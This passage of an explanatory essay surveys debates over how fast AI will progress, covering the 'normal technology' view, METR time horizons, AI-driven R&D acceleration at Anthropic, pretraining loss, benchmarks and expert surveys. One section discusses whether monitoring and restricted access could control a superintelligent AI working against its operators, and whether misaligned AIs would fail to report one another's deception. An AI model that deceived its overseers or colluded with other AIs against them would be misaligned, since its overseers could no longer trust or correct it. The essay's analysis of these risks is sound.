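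The example underestimates the success rate of an AI that notices and repairs its own mistakes. If the 95% system catches and repairs half of its errors, its success rate per step rises to 97.5%, and it completes 60% of the 20-step tasks. The same arithmetic also gives some support to the imminent view, because slow gains in reliability can make long tasks practical rather abruptly. Raising the success rate per step from 95% to 99% increases the success rate on a 100-step task from almost zero to more than a third.

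### Bottlenecks outside the laboratory

Narayanan and Kapoor think their argument would hold even if AI took over AI research and methods improved extremely fast. Suppose, for illustration, that a method takes two years to invent, five years to become a dependable product and fifteen years to spread. Inventing it instantly would shorten the process from 22 years to 20.

They made this point more directly in a September 2025 guide to the essay, published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They argue that the obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI lie largely outside the AI, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. This is why the original essay covers recursive self-improvement only briefly. In a footnote to the guide, they concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI does achieve self-improvement.

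Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. Modern humans have much the same biology as their distant ancestors but are vastly more powerful because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another such tool, so they compare AI alone with people who use AI. AI alone is far better at chess, but they expect this to be true of few real-world tasks. They predict, for example, that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting elections or persuading others to act against their own interests.

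Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, gives the idea of an outside bottleneck a mathematical form. Luuk, a researcher at Pfizer and the University of Tartu, models discovery as a search through a pool of hypotheses, of which a fraction r are worth testing. With probability β, the researcher picks the best hypothesis available, and otherwise picks one at random. The chance that the next test succeeds is then

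β + (1 − β) · r

Greater intelligence raises β but does not shorten a test. Luuk compares an ordinary researcher, with a β of 0.1, to a superintelligent one, with a β of 0.9. If one hypothesis in ten is good, their chances of success per test are 19% and 91%, so the superintelligence makes discoveries 4.8 times as fast. As good hypotheses become rarer, its advantage grows toward ninefold (0.9/0.1) but never exceeds that, however hard the problem is.

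In Luuk's simulations, a researcher who always chose perfectly needed 902 units of time to finish when each test took 100 units, and 9.4 when each test took one. Both totals are about nine times the length of a test, so the work would take about nine hours if each test took an hour, and about nine years if each test were a year-long clinical trial.

The ninefold limit comes from the values Luuk chose for β, not from measurement. If an ordinary researcher's β were 0.01, the limit would be ninetyfold. Luuk also holds the length of a test fixed, but a real AI might run many tests at once, find quicker ones or replace some with simulations. "Slow" in this paper means months to years. The result is evidence against a takeoff that depends on new physical technology and lasts only days, but *AI 2027* allows more time than that. Luuk also accepts that the bottleneck largely doesn't apply to purely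 digital fields, and AI research is mostly digital. The paper therefore gives much stronger support for gradual progress in drugs and machines than in AI itself.

### Resilience and better evidence

Luuk would rather limit what AI systems can reach and do than how intelligent they are. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly want people to control AI with methods that engineers already use for other systems, such as restricted access, monitoring, independent audits and automatic shut-offs. They expect more and more jobs to consist of this kind of control.

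Narayanan and Kapoor oppose nonproliferation, meaning policies that keep powerful AI in few hands, such as licensing or a ban on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If AI could escape human control, it would help to have only a few developers to watch. But if AI is normal technology, they think the main dangers come from people and companies using it to gain power, and restrictions would help the largest companies do that. They argue that restrictions would also make society fragile. When many applications depend on one model, a single flaw exposes them all, much as computer worms exploited the dominance of Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. If somebody stole a restricted model or trained a cheap equivalent, society would have few other defenses.

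Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that spreading open models widely, which they think would help if AI is a normal technology, could make a superintelligence harder to contain. They doubt that a compromise between the two views' policies would work, and prefer policies that are useful, or at least harmless, whichever view is right.

Most of these policies build resilience, the capacity to limit harm and recover from it. A request for a model to write a persuasive email does not show whether the email is for marketing or fraud, but an email filter can still stop a fraudulent email before it reaches the victim. Companies that supply materials for synthetic biology can screen orders whether or not the customer used AI. Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They put promoting open models in a separate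 category of policies, which they say governments should pursue cautiously and be ready to abandon if AI develops differently than expected.

Narayanan and Kapoor's other main recommendation is to make reducing uncertainty a policy goal in itself. Governments could fund research on how criminals actually use AI, tell researchers which evidence would change policy, and require companies to report failures. Narayanan and Kapoor would not base policy on estimates of the probability of catastrophe, because there is no record of similar events or precise model to calculate it from.

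In 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson accepted Kapoor and Narayanan's account of slow effects on jobs but argued that AI's dangers still justify extraordinary government action. Kapoor and Narayanan reply in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that their case on misuse never depended on slow adoption, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organization to change its habits. They say the risk depends on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more. They grant that restricting access may help, but only for a few months at most, because open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. They would use that time to protect hospitals, schools and power grids. They also admit that resilience requires many agencies and companies to work together, and that the American government is bad at this. Their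 preferred policy may therefore be the hardest to carry out in time.

### Six objections

The AI Futures Project's reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, disputes six claims in the essay. Narayanan and Kapoor answered some of it in their guide but declined to go point by point, because they felt it mostly did not address what they had argued.

Much of the disagreement is about how quickly people adopt AI. The AI Futures Project argues that the most aggressive users set the pace, so it makes little difference if hospitals are cautious. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without their hospitals' involvement. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such figures don't show how people use AI. Most doctors in an American Medical Association survey used AI, but the uses counted included transcribing notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second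 opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Narayanan and Kapoor make a good case about doctors, but the AI Futures Project's scenario depends mainly on adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces. Their reply leaves these groups out, and their original essay explicitly excludes military AI.

The AI Futures Project also denies that learning from the real world has to be slow, because AI could eventually need as little experience as the teenage driver does. AI might even learn how societies work from ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of daily conversations. The guide does not answer this argument directly, but Narayanan and Kapoor partly anticipated it in the original essay. They wrote that language models can already learn some tasks from a few examples, and that there may be no single breakthrough that extends this ability to every task. Another possible answer,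 based on Luuk's model, is that a better learner needs fewer experiments but still has to wait for each one to finish. Both sides agree that AI will take over AI research without a sudden jump, but they disagree about how fast this will happen.

The AI Futures Project also sees no reason why the limits of ability should lie near the human level. The best forecasters were once professional pundits, then talented amateurs, and then teams with statistical tools, so a ceiling set in 1980 would have been too low. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that this supports their view, since people improved by using better tools and data, and AI will help them improve further. That reply makes their prediction very hard to test, because a human team that may use any AI could hardly do worse than an AI alone. Their original prediction allowed the humans only simple automated tools, which makes it easier to disprove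 and more informative.

The two sides disagree about control largely because they disagree about superintelligence. The AI Futures Project thinks monitoring and restricted access are valuable while AI is close to human level, but would fail against a far more capable AI that was working against its operators. It compares such an AI to a hostile intelligence agency, against which a good password is little help. Narayanan and Kapoor say that it does not seem particularly hard to control an AI without first aligning it, or making sure that it shares its developers' aims. Their best argument is that developers can inspect an AI's internals and use other AIs to detect deception. The AI Futures Project replies that this fails if the other AIs are misaligned too. Narayanan and Kapoor offer no plan for that case, presumably because they do not expect it to arise.

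Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could establish whether it is. They contrast this with nuclear war, whose probability more research would not settle. The AI Futures Project finds this distinction incoherent. Forecasts of nuclear war before 2050 on the website Metaculus also vary widely, with the middle half of forecasts ranging from 16% to 40%. The project adds that uncertainty is a poor reason to act as if one were safe, and cites people who dismissed a COVID-19 pandemic as too speculative in early 2020. Narayanan and Kapoor have not answered this criticism. The objection to the distinction seems right, but they never tell governments to ignore speculative risks, and they call for more research on them.

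Finally, the AI Futures Project objects to putting off preparation for distant dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor decline to look beyond a world of advanced but controllable AI. They say that looking further would be as futile as trying to predict computers at the start of the Industrial Revolution. The AI Futures Project guesses that this puts the dangers 50 to 100 years away, and argues that even if they are that distant, people should start preparing now, as they should have done with antibiotic resistance. Asked for scenarios for 2035 or 2045, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such forecasts make sense only within their critics' worldview, because human choices could lead to radically different futures. They therefore give no dates, which leaves planners without any idea of how long they have to prepare.

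### The gradual view in 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that a breakthrough should not make anyone doubt their view, because their view concerns AI's effects, not how fast its abilities grow. They have since changed how they talk about self-improvement. The 2025 guide presented their framework as valid even if AI began to improve itself, and said researchers were nowhere close to that point. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk at a machine-learning conference in July, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement. He still thinks that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. In October, on The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), he made the wider case that past technological revolutions offer a guide to this one.

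In November, days after METR's report on Anthropic, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organization called STABL in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. Part of its work will be to measure progress toward self-improvement, which they say they take seriously. They still expect human and organizational change to determine how fast AI affects the world, but they criticize people who identify a bottleneck without looking for ways to ease it. If clinical trials delay new drugs, for example, they want to find ways to speed up the trials. Faster trials would help patients but would also make AI's effects less gradual.

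Those who expect gradual change respond to the year's technical results mainly by arguing that AI is improving much faster at tasks with easily checked answers than at open-ended ones. When leading AI agents attempted open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers. Even the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which a mathematician at Anthropic found with Claude, is consistent with this view, because a computer can check a proof. Williams counts that proof among the year's evidence for the imminent view.

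*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) provides evidence that is harder to explain this way. Owen and Bye, of Epoch AI, asked recent models to invent a training technique as good as one from a new paper that the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. Since the improvement was easy to measure, the models' problem was probably a lack of good ideas. These results are early and based on a single technique. They are also compatible with METR's finding, because AI could greatly speed up research while people still supplied the most original ideas.

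The AI researcher Lambert reached a similar conclusion about the pace. In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), Lambert accepted that AI is helping to improve AI and expected a year or more of rapid progress, but not a fast takeoff. By September, in *When will average people feel AI's impact?* (2026), Lambert called AI "a rounding error in everyday life" and suggested that the revolution could take a century.

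Williams describes what a skeptic can still reasonably believe after such a year. Under his "responsible AI scepticism", a skeptic accepts that AI is progressing rapidly and that machines could in principle do anything the human mind does, and avoids confident predictions that progress is about to stop. This skeptic agrees with the imminent view about the direction of change, but expects self-improvement to be slower, superintelligence to be less powerful and more uneven, and society to change more gradually.

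Williams argues partly that the imminent view predicts the largest and fastest transformation in human history within a few years, and that because such transformations rarely happen, it takes unusually strong evidence to make one likely. This is a sensible starting point, though the COVID-19 example shows its limits. Williams does not treat the argument as decisive, and he thinks the possibility that the imminent view is right should weigh heavily on collective decisions, even for people who doubt it.

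## What the measurements show and how each side reads them

Both sides mostly argue from the same measurements: how long a task AI can complete, how fast one company's models are improving, and how well models predict text. Each of these series appears to have sped up recently, but they measure different things and did not all speed up at the same time.

### Time horizons

A time horizon expresses an AI's ability as a length of human work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. An AI then attempts every task six times. Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts the AI's chance of success, p, from the human time, t. In a simple form the curve is

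p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where h is the time horizon and k describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the AI succeeds half the time. With a horizon of eight hours and a k of 1, it would succeed at 80% of two-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks.

The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an AI can work unattended. When an AI can do a task, it usually finishes several times faster than a person would. The 50% success rate that defines the horizon is an average, and an AI's chances can vary widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again would therefore help with only some of its failures.

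METR's first data set, from March 2025, showed horizons doubling about every seven months since 2019. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) enlarged the set from 170 to 228 tasks and more than doubled the number that take people eight hours or longer. The long-run trend hardly changed, but the recent trend became much steeper.

| Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
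| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

The forum post *METR Time Horizons* describes the change more cautiously, as growth of about threefold per year before 2024 (doubling every seven and a half months) and about tenfold per year since (doubling every three and a half months).

Part of the difference between METR's two versions comes from the choice of tasks. On the new set, the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and GPT-5's rose by 55%, although neither model had changed. Shorter horizons for old models and longer ones for new models make the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new set is better, but says the trend depends somewhat on which tasks are included.

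For someone who holds the imminent view, the obvious next step is to extend the trend line. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours. Reaching a working year, about 2,000 hours, would take 7.4 more doublings. If horizons double every 89 days, that happens in late 2027. With the four-month doubling time that Kokotajlo assumed in April, it happens in mid-2028, and at the long-run rate in early 2030. All three dates are soon by the standards of the gradual view, so its defenders mostly question what the line measures and seldom dispute its slope.

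The newest models are hard to place on the line. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. When a model succeeds at nearly every task, there are few failures to show where its ability ends. The longest tasks are also the least well measured. People had completed timed attempts at only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR estimated the lengths of the others. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

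This uncertainty affects forecasts less than the choice between the long-run and the recent trend does. If horizons double every four months, starting from 5.3 hours instead of 12 delays the 2,000-hour mark by about five months, and starting from 66 hours brings it forward by about ten.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found the same pattern in METR's human data. METR ignores failed human attempts and treats its time estimates as exact. Changing these assumptions moved the doubling time by less than 10%, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every task takes people twice as long as METR estimates, every model's horizon doubles and the slope stays the same. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best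 people, those tasks look shorter than they should, and progress has been faster than the chart shows.

A more basic question is whether multiplying the time a task takes humans by a given amount always makes it harder for an AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption that it does and recalculated the time horizons of 26 AIs. Among tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly more difficult for the AIs. Raising an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

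Leading models crossed that easy stretch between GPT-4, at about four minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at an hour, so the measurements probably exaggerate some of the rapid growth since 2023. But growth stayed fast afterward, in a range where Fithian's scale behaves roughly as METR assumed, which is a good reason to take the recent trend seriously. Claude Opus 4.5 came out nine months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet and had a horizon of 320 minutes on the new tasks, a doubling about every 113 days.

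*METR Time Horizons* expects the pace to fall back in 2026 or 2027. It says companies have been rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practices tasks and learns from its score, but can't keep raising that stage's share of their computing power once the share is large. The post still gives a median of three years to AGI, so even a temporary burst of growth can support short timelines.

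Skeptics have a better argument when they say the tasks are unrealistic. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* makes this case, and METR concedes much of it. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR compares the AI to a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, so an AI with a 12-hour horizon in software might have a horizon of a few minutes in another field.

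### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Time horizons for public models are weak evidence of whether AI is speeding up AI research, because companies use their newest models internally first. To find out, METR sent staff into Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the staff did the work of about two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews, and examined data on test results, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

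The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. METR found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Alternative analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

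Overall, METR judged that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the increase. If so, progress without AI would be 1.2 times as fast as in the earlier period, and AI is speeding it up by a factor of about 1.7 (2/1.2). That matches the figure Lifland and colleagues used to revise their forecast.

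Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and a table of what it was not free to discuss. It also says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to combine them. The redacted evidence is therefore not clear proof that AI caused most of the speed-up, but without it outsiders cannot check that claim, which is the one that matters most to the imminent view.

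In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that a doubling of overall progress implies a far larger effect on researchers. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. She reasons that AI improves through better software and more computing power for training. If software normally provides between half and two-thirds of the improvement, and computing power grows no faster than before, software must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for doubt about how much of the speed-up came from AI.

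Better software in turn requires both labor and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so four times the labor only doubles the pace. A two- to threefold increase in pace therefore requires four to nine times the labor. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she roughly estimates that ten times the labor is needed, as if each researcher did ten days' work every day.

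Cotra points out that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold, but this is weak support. In a May review of an earlier risk report, METR (2026) found that a survey of Anthropic's staff provided little evidence about the level of risk. It criticized the survey's small sample and question framing, and noted that responses to similar surveys had been unreliable. Cotra's estimate also depends heavily on the role of computing power. If experiments account for two-thirds of the input to research, as Ho and Whitfill estimate, she should cube the increase in pace instead of squaring it, and the range becomes 8 to 27. Either Anthropic's researchers have become astonishingly productive, or something besides AI labor explains part of the speed-up.

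The forum writer nostalgebraist proposes such an explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024). OpenAI's scores on the ECI began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which learn through large-scale reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. AI agents were not yet good enough to have caused the speedup. Anthropic's scores showed no such change until late 2025, when they sped up by a similar amount. Perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit a year later, in which case each company would have doubled its pace once, without a feedback loop.

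Public data alone cannot settle which explanation is right, but the two predict different things. If AI is driving the acceleration, Anthropic's pace should rise again as its models improve. If the late arrival of reinforcement learning caused it, the pace should stay near its new level or fall. METR accepts that causes other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. Anthropic's redactions include METR's reasons for thinking that AI now accounts for most of the effect.

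In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) says one could argue from public models alone that ability jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise grew at the old rate, but he thinks the scores of unreleased models rule this out. A single jump would bring every later milestone forward by the same few months, whereas a faster rate would bring distant milestones forward by years. Mowshowitz also notes that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too.

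Anthropic and its evaluator, METR, had already disagreed about how to read this kind of evidence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

### Pretraining loss

Later in November, OpenAI published a measurement of pretraining loss, which doesn't depend on benchmarks. Pretraining loss describes how badly a model predicts text before its later training. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities. A model that always gave the right token a 50% chance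 would have a loss of 0.69, and a model that was always certain and right would have a loss of zero.

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the figures and proposed that developers use them in shared safety standards. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of data, and that later techniques mostly make use of that intelligence. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same code, which OpenAI took from its codebase and had kept out of their training.

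In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the old rate and takes just under a year at the new one.

Because the loss uses natural logarithms, the geometric average probability of the correct next token is e^(−loss). A fall in loss from 0.91 to 0.76 raises this probability from 40% to 47%. (With base-2 logarithms, the same losses would mean 53% and 59%.) The gain multiplies over a sequence, so the probability that the model assigns to an exact line of 20 tokens becomes about 20 times as high (e^(20 × 0.15)).

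*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase, highlights the flat part of the chart. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite coming out almost three years apart, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress between them must have come from later training and the move to reasoning models. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. Mowshowitz takes this as further evidence that progress is accelerating and will continue to accelerate. According to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), Pachocki expects a similar burst of advances in training algorithms as early as 2027, partly thanks to AI.

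In *gw's Shortform*, the forum user gw (2026) suggests that the steep fall comes from OpenAI catching up after two years of failing to scale up pretraining. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once, and METR's line bends at the same time. OpenAI may have fixed its problems, applied two years of ordinary human research together, and then used computing power that it had been unable to use well before. If so, the fall should slow down once the company has caught up. gw does not claim to know that this is true, but says that METR should have treated it as the default explanation. That seems fair, since it fits the public record and needs no new feedback loop.

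Better data could also lower the loss without better model design. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on every combination of yearly public methods and yearly public data from 2019 to 2025. Improved data made training 12 times as efficient, and improved methods only 3.7 times. Their models were tiny compared with OpenAI's, so the proportions may not hold for larger models. But OpenAI's test uses only code, and a company that put more or better code into its training data would expect to do well on it.

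The shape of the chart could be a measurement artefact, as Ord has warned, and OpenAI admits that its test set is small. One possible cause is the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, which OpenAI changed between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer splits the same code into 10% fewer tokens, each token carries more information and is harder to predict. A model's loss would then rise from 0.91 to 1.01 even if it predicted the code exactly as well as before, which would hide more than four years of progress at the old rate. If OpenAI did not correct for the change, pretraining may have improved steadily while the chart looked flat, and the contrast between the two lines could be smaller than it appears. The change would not explain why loss fell so quickly in 2026, and Mowshowitz doubts that the pattern is an artefact.

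Even a perfectly measured loss leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes later. Kaplan (2026) made this point in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, where he published Anthropic's own loss curve and compared loss with ECI scores. Models with nearly equal loss can differ greatly in ability. Lorica gives the clear example of GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Kaplan still considers loss an excellent research tool because it helps predict how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he thinks it has serious drawbacks as a basis for limiting development.

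The two kinds of measurement have now diverged in both directions. Around 2024, ECI scores began rising faster while OpenAI's loss stayed almost flat. In 2026, OpenAI's loss fell sharply, but neither the ECI nor MCI, a similar index that METR uses, showed a matching change. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis, suggested on December 5, that the gap arises because models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens before they answer. A model with better pretraining may make poorer use of that extra thinking, or the reverse, and loss would not reflect the difference. Until someone tests this hypothesis, a sevenfold change in the slope of the loss is poor evidence for a change of similar size in the growth of ability.

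### Test scores and useful work

Benchmarks also differ from ordinary work in ways that make AI look more capable. In SWE-bench Verified, a common coding benchmark, an AI tries to fix real problems in software projects, and automatic tests check the result. In March 2026, researchers asked maintainers of such projects to review fixes that had passed, and the maintainers would have rejected about half, according to METR's *Notes*. An AI that passes the tests on 80% of problems might therefore produce acceptable work on only 40%. Correcting for a constant rejection rate would lower estimates of AI ability without changing the trend. The correction would slow the trend only if the rejection rate rose as tasks became longer, which is plausible because longer tasks give an AI more chances to write code that works but that nobody wants to maintain.

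In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added much longer and more open-ended tasks to try to include less tidy work. Some abilities kept growing exponentially, but models did worse where they needed judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that Kapoor was unsurprised by the weak results on open-ended tasks and welcomed the new kind of test. The failure to design useful evaluations is especially awkward for the imminent view, because deciding what to measure is part of AI research.

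An earlier analysis by Epoch AI supports the same conclusion. It found that progress sped up around the arrival of reasoning models on three of the four measures it examined, all of them in coding and mathematics. Progress did not speed up on the fourth, WeirdML V2, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code without any outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that companies had not aimed their reinforcement learning at that kind of work. If so, progress speeds up where companies focus their training, and AI will improve quickly at any task they can turn into a scorable exercise. The two sides disagree about how much of the economy consists of such tasks.

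Mathematics shows how far AI can go in such a field. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* reports that in October 2026 the company's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. METR's scale can't rate a problem like this because no human ever finished it. The proof rules out the idea that AI can only repeat what people already know. But the same year's models could not design an evaluation that METR's staff wanted to use, so a forecast that treats ability as one number will be wrong about at least one of these tasks.

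Speeding up one task also raises a worker's overall productivity by less than the speedup, because the rest of the work takes as long as before. If an engineer spends 30% of the week writing code and the rest on meetings, planning and review, AI that makes the coding ten times as fast cuts the time for the week's work to 73%, making the engineer 1.37 times as productive. Instant coding would raise that only to 1.43. Anthropic's contributors merge eight times as much code a day as before AI, but from this Thomas Kwa, in METR's *Notes*, infers only that coding agents have made individual researchers more than twice as productive. The eightfold figure counts all merged code, while progress depends on how much of that code is useful.

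None of these series measures how many people use AI or what they produce with it. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced time horizons, says it is unclear how the growth it found corresponds to real-world impact. People who hold the gradual view prefer to look at adoption, wages and output, where the changes so far are much smaller. But those figures can miss rapid AI progress, since total output can stay close to its trend until late in even a fast takeoff.

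## Why informed people disagree

Even people who follow these measurements closely give dates for advanced AI that are decades apart. Some of that gap exists because they are often forecasting different events.

### Who expects what

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports one of the more careful recent surveys. Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the institute polled a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments).

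Panelists gave the year in which they expected most of the panel to agree that AGI exists. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as human labor. The median expert answered 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047.

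Those dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, to which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Without that assumption, the experts' 50% chance by 2050 becomes 40%, and their 75% chance by 2065 becomes 60%, so the chance of AGI reaches 50% around 2057. The same calculation gives a 20% chance by 2039, so the typical expert on the panel does not rule out a fairly early date. These adjusted figures are approximate because they combine medians from separate answers.

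Anthropic's staff expect much more of AI in the next few years than the American public does. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of staff and 39% of American adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers.

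*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the survey, describes how the two groups were polled. Anthropic polled 1,334 employees from every department on August 9–12, and Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults through an opt-in online panel on August 11–23. Both groups judged when AI would be technically able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled expert, whether or not any company would use it. They largely agreed about what AI can do now. Depending on the question, 12% to 21% of the public answered "don't know", an option staff didn't have, and the analysis left those answers out. Leaving them out cannot explain the gap in expectations, because even if 21% gave that answer about Nobel-level discoveries, counting them all as doubters would only lower the public figure from 39% to 31%.

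Sacher and colleagues also used an economic model to calculate the American growth rate in 2030 implied by each person's answers. According to the Korean summary, the median was 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for staff. The staff figure is close to 19%, the rate at which output doubles in four years, as in Christiano's slow takeoff. But these growth rates depend on the model as well as the answers, and few of the people surveyed would have named such numbers themselves.

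It is harder to establish why Anthropic's staff expect so much. They see new models before the public does and already get more out of AI, with 59% saying that a task takes a quarter of the time or less with it, compared with 26% of adults who use AI at work. But people who expect AI to change everything are also more likely to apply for a job at Anthropic. Tech Brew (2025) reported that the team behind an earlier survey of AI researchers thought it supported the idea that AI looks more impressive from farther away ("distance lends enchantment"). Anthropic's staff are an obvious exception. The team also complained that a few powerful people drown out the wide range of views among researchers.

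*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported another survey in November, in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This is a preference rather than a forecast, since someone may want a slowdown because they think superintelligence is near or because today's companies seem careless. The figure also combines support for slowing with support for stopping, which are very different policies. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) found in September that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. In October, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right, and 8% thought it was too slow. Researchers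 and the public may agree more about slowing AI than Anthropic's staff and the public do about dates.

### How the wording moves the answer

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, provides the best-known example of the effect of wording. The survey collected predictions from 2,778 published AI researchers in October 2023, and it produced the dates of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for machines that can do every occupation. An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that outperforms humans at every task should also be able to do every occupation, and the two dates should be almost the same. Perhaps people think of a test when they read "task" and of a nurse or a judge when they read "occupation".

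| Who answered, and when | Event | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, October 2023 | Machines outperform humans at every task | Median 2047 |
| AI researchers, October 2023 | Machines can do every occupation | Median 2116 |
| Expert panel, April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | Median 2050, if before 2100 |
| Superforecasters, April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | Median 2047, if before 2100 |
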